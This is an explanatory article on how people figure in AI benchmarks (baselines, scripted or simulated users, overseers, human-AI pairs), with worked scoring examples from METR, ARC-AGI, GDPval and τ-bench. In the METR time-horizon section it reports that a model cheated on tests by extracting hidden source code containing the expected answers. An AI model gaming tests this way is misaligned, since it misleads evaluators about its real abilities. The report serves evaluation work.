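# The role of the human in AI benchmarks: baseline, operator, overseer or half of the pair

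## Four roles a person can have in a test of an AI system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, researchers and government bodies use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and, often, with people. The tasks may be exam questions, faults in a computer program or medical images. The public usually sees the result as one figure for the AI, such as the percentage of questions it got right.

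A test of an AI system normally involves a person in some role. The person may be a baseline, who does the same tasks first to give the AI a score to beat; an operator, who types in the instructions and answers the AI's questions; an overseer, who checks its work afterwards; or half of a pair, who does the tasks jointly with the AI. Depending on the person's role, the same AI on the same tasks can look like a replacement for a person, a help to a person, or a system that does better without one.

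### How a test produces a score

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free software package for testing language models (programs that reply to text with text), splits a test into three parts that can describe almost any benchmark. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with their correct answers. The solver is the procedure that produces the AI's answer. It can be one question and one reply, or a long session in which an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools) runs commands and reads the results. The scorer is the success rule, which compares the output with the correct answer and marks it right or wrong. The score is the average of these marks.

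The UK AI Security Institute's example code for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, sends each question to the model once and has a language model grade the free-text reply against the reference answer. In another example, an agent searches a sealed-off computer for a hidden string of characters and passes if the string appears in the answer it submits. The agent gets three attempts, and the same AI could well score lower with only one.

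A score is therefore a property of the whole arrangement of tasks, procedure and rule, but AI researchers mostly write as if it were a property of the AI. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they treat a good mark on mathematics problems and the ability to do mathematics as the same thing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is more cautious. It describes automated benchmarks as useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but unable to meet every objective.

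None of the three parts specifies a role for a person. A person becomes part of the test through the procedure, or through a second score that the testers collect for comparison.

### The same hundred X-rays, four ways

Suppose a hospital wants to test an AI system that reads wrist X-rays. It collects 100 images for which later examinations have confirmed whether there was a fracture. The task is to answer "fracture" or "no fracture" for each image. A radiologist can have four roles in this test.

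As a **baseline**, she reads the 100 images alone and the AI reads them separately. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, used as the score to compare an AI with. The conditions have to match too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities, asks for the same instructions, response format and access to tools. It also asks for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits tests of general abilities but not of X-ray reading, where a hospital would want to know how the AI compares with radiologists. According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working on its own, surpasses the human baseline.

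As a **fixed operator**, she loads each image, pastes in the referral note, and answers from a card if the AI asks which side hurts or when the patient fell. She offers no opinion on the images. A fixed operator is a person, or a stand-in for one, whose behaviour the test holds constant so that only the AI varies. If the hospital tests a second AI, the card stays the same. The stand-in can be another language model, called a simulated user. In *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work by typing commands into a computer, the model GLM-5.3 plays the user from a script. It may not change the goal, reveal withheld information early, claim knowledge of the computer that a user could not have, or do any of the agent's work.

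These restrictions matter because the operator's conduct can decide the result. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies that conduct on purpose. In the paper's example, an airline agent has to rebook a passenger on the cheapest economy flights of the following day. With nobody to consult, the agent kept the original business cabin, changed the booking without authorisation and failed. When it worked with the human as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, got permission for the change and passed. With the human in the lead, it also passed but took 50% more conversational turns. Most agent benchmarks leave this out. Wu and colleagues observe that they typically model the user as someone who hands over a task, holds some preferences or judges the result from outside.

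As an **overseer**, the radiologist sees the AI's answer for each image and accepts, rejects or corrects it. The test measures whether her verdicts are correct. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers the equivalent job in software, where a person reviews an agent's changes to a program. It formally defines verifiability as the expected agreement between the person's judgement and the truth. Verifiability falls if the reviewer is careless or the agent's work is hard to follow. The latter is a current problem, as Wang and colleagues found that agents' repairs for a widely used set of software faults were consistently longer than the reference repairs.

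Measuring how often an overseer agrees with the correct answers can also make the overseer look better than they are. If the AI reads 85 of the 100 X-rays correctly, a radiologist who accepts every answer without looking will be right 85 times but catch none of the 15 errors.

As **half of a pair**, she works through the images together with the AI, and only their joint answer counts. Some authors call this pair a centaur. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from the labour market, uses the word to distinguish people who collaborate with an agent from people who supervise one. "Pair" is a loose term. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by how the team worked and found five types. In one of the studies they mention, a person and an AI check faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI work on an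 aerial photography mission. Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one type carry over to another, and there is no obvious reason to assume they do.

An overseer and half of a pair can look identical to someone watching, but they differ in what the testers score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems it covered, the AI gave its input and the human then made the final decision. A radiologist working this way is an overseer if the testers score her verdicts on the AI's answers, and half of a pair if they score the diagnosis that goes into the patient's file.

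### H, A and T

H is the score of the human alone, A is the score of the AI alone, and T is the score of the two together. If the radiologist gets 70 of the 100 X-rays right, the AI 85 and the pair 80, then H = 70, A = 85 and T = 80.

The AI then beats the human baseline by 15 (A − H). The **uplift**, T − H, is the pair's score minus the score of the human alone, which is +10 here. The **gain over the AI alone**, T − A, is −5. **Synergy** means that the pair beats both the human alone and the AI alone, so T − H and T − A must both be positive. This example has uplift without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues define synergy in the same way and call positive uplift "human augmentation". Where a lower number is better, as with errors or minutes taken, the signs have to be reversed.

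The same results therefore support three conclusions: the AI outperforms the radiologist, the AI helps the radiologist, and the radiologist and AI together do worse than the AI alone.

A pair can score 80 even when the AI alone scores 85, because someone has to choose an answer when the two members disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the radiologist and the AI are both right on 60, only she is right on 10, only the AI is right on 25, and both are wrong on 5. That gives H = 70 and A = 85. Where the two agree, the pair gives the shared answer, which makes 60 correct. They disagree on 35 images. Siding with the AI every time would bring the total to 85, and choosing correctly every time would bring it to 95. If the radiologist yields on 15 of the 25 images where only the AI is right, and holds firm on 5 of the 10 where only she is right, the pair gets 20 more correct and scores 80. Synergy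 was possible, but the pair lacked a good way of telling whose answer to trust.

Real experiments produce both patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked on several tasks with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. The experiments in their review date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the AI systems are old. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) quotes newer results from CentaurEval, a coding benchmark designed for collaboration between people and agents.

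| Task | H | A | T | A − H | Uplift (T − H) | Gain over the AI alone (T − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist X-rays (invented example) | 70 | 85 | 80 | +15 | +10 | −5 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, % correct | 55 | 73 | 69 | +18 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds, % correct | 81 | 73 | 90 | −8 | +9 | +17 |
| CentaurEval coding tasks, % passed | 18.89 | 0.67 | 31.11 | −18.22 | +12.22 | +30.44 |

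The hotel reviews repeat the X-ray example almost exactly. With the birds, the AI scores below the human baseline, but adding it to the human raised the score from 81 to 90. Anyone who had only compared the two would have rejected the system. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The CentaurEval figures fit the same pattern but deserve some caution, because the benchmark was built for collaboration and the AI is an unusual partner, passing fewer than one task in a hundred on its own.

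### Which question each comparison answers

Comparing A with H shows whether the AI can do the task to the standard of the people who set the baseline. A test with a fixed operator also bears on that question, because it ranks AI systems under equal conditions. Uplift shows whether the AI helps a particular person, and someone weaker or stronger at the task would start from a different H. Neither settles whether an organisation should keep having the person and the AI work together. Khosravi and Huo's rule is to keep the joint workflow only if, on average, T beats both H and A, each by whatever margin the organisation requires, which may be zero. Estimating these two differences takes care, because a hospital that runs the joint workflow does not see what the person or the AI would have done alone.

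In medical imaging, whether clinicians with AI support come out ahead can depend on whether they are compared with clinicians alone or with the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies, published in 2024 and 2025, in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI support. Each judgement was a probability p, scored as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the condition was present and 0 if it was not, so a perfect score is 1. In all six settings, clinicians with the AI scored higher than clinicians without it but lower than the AI alone, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. In one of the chest X-ray settings, with 875 readings, the uplift was 0.0185 and the shortfall against the AI alone was 0.0246.

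The rule has exceptions. If the law requires a radiologist to sign every report, the AI can't be used alone, so A no longer matters to the decision and an uplift of +10 is a good reason to use the system. Vaccaro and colleagues accept uplift as the right measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They also point out that a count of correct answers gives every error the same weight. Including a radiologist may still be worthwhile when the pair gets five fewer readings right than the AI alone, if she prevents a few rare mistakes that would do serious harm.

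Which of these tests deserves the most effort is disputed, but even Kulveit and colleagues, who want more tests of people and AI together, would keep tests of the AI alone because they answer a different question. Mistakes arise when the person's role in the test doesn't match the question. A manager who reads A − H = 15 and expects 15 more correct X-ray readings once the radiologist has the system will get 10. If the manager instead measures the uplift and concludes that the pair is the best arrangement available, the hospital will get five fewer correct readings than the AI alone would have supplied. A fixed operator's result cannot predict T at all, because the card replaces the radiologist's judgement.

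Studies of people working with AI often don't measure how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working without it. Only 171 of them, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. The rest can show whether the AI helped, but not whether it would have done better by itself.

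## The human as the score to beat

The score of 70 in the X-ray example came from one radiologist. A colleague might have scored 62 or 78, and the AI's lead would then have been 23 or 7 instead of 15. When an AI is compared with "humans", the score to beat depends on which people are chosen, how long they get, what they may use, and how their separate results are combined into one number.

### Making a baseline

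*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Its items on human baselines would suit most other benchmarks. Under the standard, a developer should report how many people took part, what qualified them and how the testers recruited them. It should also report their scores with a measure of uncertainty, any difference between their test and the AI's, how long they had, how long they took, which tools they could use and what motivated them to try hard. A developer without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds agreed on by a panel of experts.

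A human baseline can mislead for several reasons, many of which come from a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, as McCaslin and colleagues report it. Small samples, which are common in machine learning, make a baseline noisy, so testers should work out in advance how many people they need. Recruitment can bias the result, for instance if every expert comes from the same research group. Testers sometimes save money by giving people a shortened test, but then the human and AI scores don't cover the same questions. Pay matters because unmotivated people score below their ability. The resulting low baseline makes the AI look more capable than it is relative to people, which exaggerates the danger in a test of weapons knowledge.

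The standard includes an invented example of good reporting. Fifteen experts with doctorates get eight hours, internet access without AI tools, and $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. They average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Even this careful baseline is imprecise. An AI that scored 55% would be seven points behind the experts' average but well inside the interval, so nobody could say with confidence that experts in general are better. The standard has no separate item for practice, although someone seeing a type of puzzle for the first time would set a different baseline from someone on their fiftieth.

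Developers fell short of this in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from that spring against the whole standard. The developers reported many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely.

The way testers combine individual results can matter more than any of these conditions. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025 by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and reported at launch that the average test-taker scored 60% and that each task had been solved by at least two people. The human score is therefore 60% if testers average the individual scores, or 100% if they count every task that at least two people solved.

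According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the successor benchmark, the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. That is below both the average person's 60% and the pooled human score of 100%. An AI that reached 85%, the threshold for the competition's grand prize, would beat the average person but not the pool, so it could truthfully be described as either better or worse than humans.

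The pooled figure does not describe any individual's performance. If ten people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a given puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.8%, so a panel of mediocre solvers looks nearly perfect. Pooling is a good way to show that the puzzles are fair, because it shows that people can solve them. The average is the right comparison for judging whether an AI outperforms a typical person.

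### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, times people on tasks and uses the times to measure how hard each task is, rather than comparing their scores with the AI's.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program, take seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR's baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

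A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For two people, that is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, where the ordinary average would give two and a half. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. Fitting the model finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

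Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If it is five times shorter, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 24 minutes, half of those that take two hours and 20% of those that take ten hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

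The human times are biased in two directions. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR leaves out the failures. Someone who gave up after six hours might have needed twelve, so counting only successes probably makes the tasks look shorter than they are. In the other direction, METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the times likely overestimate how long an expert needs, because the baseliners start with much less context than a professional has in their own job.

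The second effect can be large. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon in contractor time could be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. METR advises readers to think of the human being timed as a new hire or a freelancer. A manager deciding whether an agent can do the work of a ten-year veteran needs a horizon measured in maintainer time.

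As AI systems have improved, METR has run short of tasks and of human times. In January 2026 it enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Changing the tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time of the best horizon, measured since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. In March METR corrected a further error in its calculations.

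Later models have exceeded the method's limit. The first two rows below are METR's January values. The third comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
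| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | depends on how METR scores cheating |

Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so a strong model fails too few tasks to estimate the upper end of the curve. The cause in the last row is cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An automatic scorer counts that as a success, but a person reviewing the run would not. METR doesn't consider any figure in that range a reliable measure of what the model can do.

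METR has since been trying other methods. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible within a budget (METR, 2026). For that contest it had already devised an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The human baseline for this comparison rests on little evidence. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), METR set it by interviewing two leading contributors to the contest and having an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind past improvements. Both approaches gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

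### Blind comparison with professional work

Many jobs produce work, such as a legal memo or a slide deck, that no program can mark right or wrong. OpenAI built GDPval to evaluate AI on such work. Professionals compare an AI's work with another professional's without being told which is which.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) recruited experts from 44 occupations, with at least 4 years' experience and 14 on average. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten to write tasks. The experts turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work. The human standard is thus a specialist doing familiar work, in contrast to METR's freelancer, who has never seen the code.

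The main results come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published. Each model produced three versions of each piece of work, and three other professionals from the same occupation graded each version against the human one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

Ties count toward the AI's score on this scale, so the 50% mark that readers tend to take as equality with the professionals is slightly too low. If an AI were exactly as good as the professionals and graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, it would win 45%, tie 10% and score 55%.

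The graders also add noise. Pairs of experts agreed on which piece of work was better 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues gave new experts a sample of the cases GPT-5 had lost, and in about 23% of their ratings the new experts judged GPT-5's work better. They rated roughly 29% of the losing pieces bad or catastrophic, and their most common verdict was acceptable but weaker than the human's. The blinding was imperfect too, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

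GDPval also shows that comparing a model with the human baseline reveals little about how much time an employer would save. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. But someone has to check the work, which took 109 minutes, and redo it when it falls short. GPT-5's work beat the human's 39% of the time, so Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a professional would redo the other 61%. The whole job is then only 1.12 times faster than without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the job takes longer than it would without AI. These overall times are calculated rather than observed from people at work, and they somewhat understate the benefit of using AI, since a tie or a near miss would not need redoing from scratch.

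The 47.6% figure dates from 2025, several generations of Claude ago. Newer work is starting to replace human graders with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses GDPval tasks but has the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite choose between the AI's work and the expert's. It still counts a win or a tie as success, but the only human involved in such a test is the expert who did the original work. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts, but that result applies only to that grader, and another model would need its own check against people.

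### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The test measures how efficiently the player works them out. It counts actions, meaning moves or clicks that affect the game, and does not count any thinking between them.

The foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game once, without instructions and with a 30-minute limit. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed it, though many games had six or more solvers. The pay led some participants to rush, abandoning hard games to look for easy ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions.

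For every level of a game, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the two middle ones if the number is even. That person's count is h. If the AI needs a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and a level it doesn't finish scores zero. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula in this form. The foundation's paper prints the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%, but its text also limits a level to 115%. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

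Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human keeps only 25% of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). On the official leaderboard, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human count, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

Later levels are harder and count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, and the weighted sum of their scores is divided by 15. Suppose an agent matches the human count on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and gets stuck on level 4. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%. A second cap limits the game's score to the weight of the levels completed, here 6/15 or 40%, so that efficiency on easy levels cannot make up for missing the hard ones. The benchmark score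 is the average over all games.

The foundation summarises its human tests by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this describes the pool of testers as a whole. The count h comes only from people who finished the level. If two of the ten finished, h is the slower one's count, and the other eight have no effect on it. A person picked at random from the ten could easily score below 100%, even though the scale defines 100% as human level.

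At release in March 2026, all four models on the official leaderboard scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that matches the human move count on only the first level of a five-level game scores 6.7% on that game, so these models either finished hardly any levels or wasted most of their moves.

Higher up the scale, quite different performances can get the same score. An agent would get 66.7% by finishing every level with about 22% more actions than the human count, or by matching the human count on the first four of five levels in every game and failing the last. *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions, to distinguish runs with the same score.

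A model can also play through a harness, which is software written by an engineer that manages what the model sees and may supply it with strategies. In the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that hand-built strategies inflate scores on games similar to those their designers knew. It keeps such results off the official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than the engineer's.

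### What finishing alone rewards

In all three benchmarks, the AI works on a task alone, with no one to ask, and receives credit for the result. GDPval puts the full context into the request, and ARC-AGI-3 tells the model to reply with its next move. An agent would gain nothing by pointing out that an instruction is ambiguous. It should always submit an attempt, because a 30% chance of success, for example, is worth 0.3 on average, while handing the task back to a person is worth zero.

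By GDPval's figures, a professional takes 109 minutes to check a piece of AI work. In an office, a bad report would waste that time before anyone started again, while a note at the outset saying "I can't do this without last year's accounts" would waste only a minute or two. Both failures score as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues list several abilities that solo tests largely ignore, including noticing gaps in one's own knowledge, asking clarifying questions and giving explanations that a colleague can use. They add that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, and argue that such tests steer AI towards replacing people.

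In one of OpenAI's experiments, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data or what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A new employee would have asked for that context, but the test could only measure how well the model guessed it.

Lee points out that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while real work often depends on other people and its goals can change along the way. METR largely agrees, and reports that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

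Solo tests are still appropriate for measuring what an AI can do without help. Kwa and colleagues built their measure partly because an AI that can carry out long projects by itself might also do dangerous things by itself, and many developers have tied safety precautions to the capabilities they measure. Human help during the test would defeat that purpose.

Solo tests are also easy to repeat. METR's human times and the foundation's action counts were expensive to collect, but they can be reused for every later model. METR can test a new model with about 1,000 runs in one or two weeks. GDPval, by contrast, needs human graders for each new model. Grading one model takes nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. At over an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours of expert time. Kulveit and colleagues recommend solo benchmarks for a first screening because they are fast, cheap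 and easy to scale.

### People who already work with AI

A human-only baseline needs people who work without AI, and in many professions they are getting harder to find. If the radiologist in the X-ray example secretly consults the AI during the test, she scores 80, which is the pair's score, and the AI's lead shrinks from 15 to 5. If the testers forbid it, they may measure someone working in an unfamiliar way. If, after years of reading images with an AI, she scores only 65 without it, the AI's lead grows to 20, even though the AI has read the same 85 images correctly in every case.

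The example baseline by McCaslin and colleagues allows the internet but no AI tools. This rule is hard to enforce because the experts take the test remotely and search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page. A supervised test centre like the one for ARC-AGI-3 can deal with cheating. The problem of habit remains for tests of legal or programming work, but ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids it because nobody plays unfamiliar grid games for a living.

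McCaslin and colleagues recommend human baselines partly because human performance is a steadier reference point than the scores of the latest AI models. It is less steady if people's working habits are changing, since lawyers tested in 2022 and in 2026 may differ in what they can do unaided. Testers could at least record the test date and how often participants use AI for that kind of work. The standard's baseline items don't explicitly include either.

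Even a carefully measured baseline of people working alone may be the wrong comparison for an employer whose staff already use AI. If a hospital's radiologists score 70 alone but 80 with the AI they use on every image, a new system that scores 78 alone would beat the human baseline but do worse than the department does now.

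## The human as a fixed operator: scripted and simulated users

The simplest fixed operator is a written prompt. Someone writes the request once, and every AI system under test receives the same words. This is inexpensive and fair, but it assumes a user who knows what the AI will need, gets every detail right and puts it all in the first message. GDPval's full-length requests came close to what such a user would write.

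People often explain what they want in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) imitates this by splitting a complete instruction, such as a school mathematics problem, into "shards" that each add one element. A simulated user then reveals the shards over several turns. By the end, the model has the same information as the original prompt gives, so a lower score must come from how the information arrived. But the simulated user never gets a detail wrong and has no decisions to make.

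### A customer with a hidden goal

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), short for tool-agent-user, is a test in which the AI has to find out what the user wants. Its tasks imitate customer service at an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), and each runs in four steps.

1. A language model playing the customer receives an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to hear both amounts.
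2. The simulated customer opens the conversation. The agent has the shop's written policy and tools for reading and changing the order database. At each turn it either uses a tool or writes to the customer, who can't see the tools at work.
3. The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop signal. The agent can take at most 30 actions.
4. A program compares the final database with the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer asked for.

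In Mei Davis's case, the return of the bottle must be the only change to the database, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is the product of the two checks, each worth 0 or 1, so the agent has to pass both.

This scoring is fast and objective because it doesn't depend on how the conversation went. It only works if the instruction leads to a single outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguities. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule, for example by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

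The simulated customer words things differently each time, so testers can repeat a task to see whether the agent is consistent. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, asks for at least one success in k attempts and would give this agent 96% for k = 2. A programmer can keep whichever attempt works, while a customer's order gets changed only once. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

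### A customer who has to do some of the work

The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk to the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company's help desk, where the agent can change the account but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. The customer has 30 tools for operating a mock phone, and the agent passes if the phone works at the end.

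Barres and colleagues also ran these tasks without a customer. The agent received a ticket describing the fault and operated the phone itself. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher with GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher with o4-mini. The faults were the same, so the difference comes from having to work through a customer, played here by another language model.

Giving the simulated customer tools also made it more reliable, because it could check whether airplane mode was on instead of inventing an answer. Human annotators found mistakes by the simulated customer in 16% of the telecom conversations, compared with 40% for the shop and 47% for the airline. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations respectively, so even a flawless agent would have failed about one shop conversation in eight.

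Some of the simulated telephone customers had personalities. One was an office administrator who handles her phone with ease, and another was a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice, although most technical support consists of bridging that gap.

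### People in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked whether simulated customers behave like people. They recruited 451 US residents to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two groups on four dimensions of behaviour, each with several measures. The table lists one or two examples from each dimension.

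| Dimension | Measure | People | A simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, communication style | Turns with polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| D1, communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| D2, information pattern | Names, order numbers and similar identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| D3, clarification | Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
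| D4, reaction to errors | Turns proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

For each measure, with M for the simulator's value and H for the human one, the similarity is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For politeness, GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48 out of 100. Averaging the measures within a dimension gives D1 to D4, which go into the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

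ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people. To calculate it, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, take the gap between the two rates in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match those participants gave in a survey afterwards.

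The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7. That score measures how well one group of participants matched the others, so it is a more realistic ceiling than 100. Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

The index combines whether the simulator sounds like a person with whether it produces the right success rate, and a benchmark builder should keep the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 61.9, but its calibration error was 0.086, nearly as low as the 0.081 between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1, which ranked first, had a higher error, 0.119. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) also found that the simulators with the most human-like dialogue were not necessarily the best at reproducing when and how an agent fails with people.

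Two other studies show that a simulator can pass one test of realism without settling whether it would pass the other. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators compared pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated users were therefore convincing to read, but this result doesn't show whether agents succeed as often with them as with real users. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and then a simulated twin of each person repeated the task. The twins' decisions about whether to buy matched the people's well, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.9, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product.

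### Why a cooperative customer makes the test easier

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and in up to 77.8% when simulators did. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models as the customer than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers that volunteer information, tolerate mistakes and never show real annoyance.

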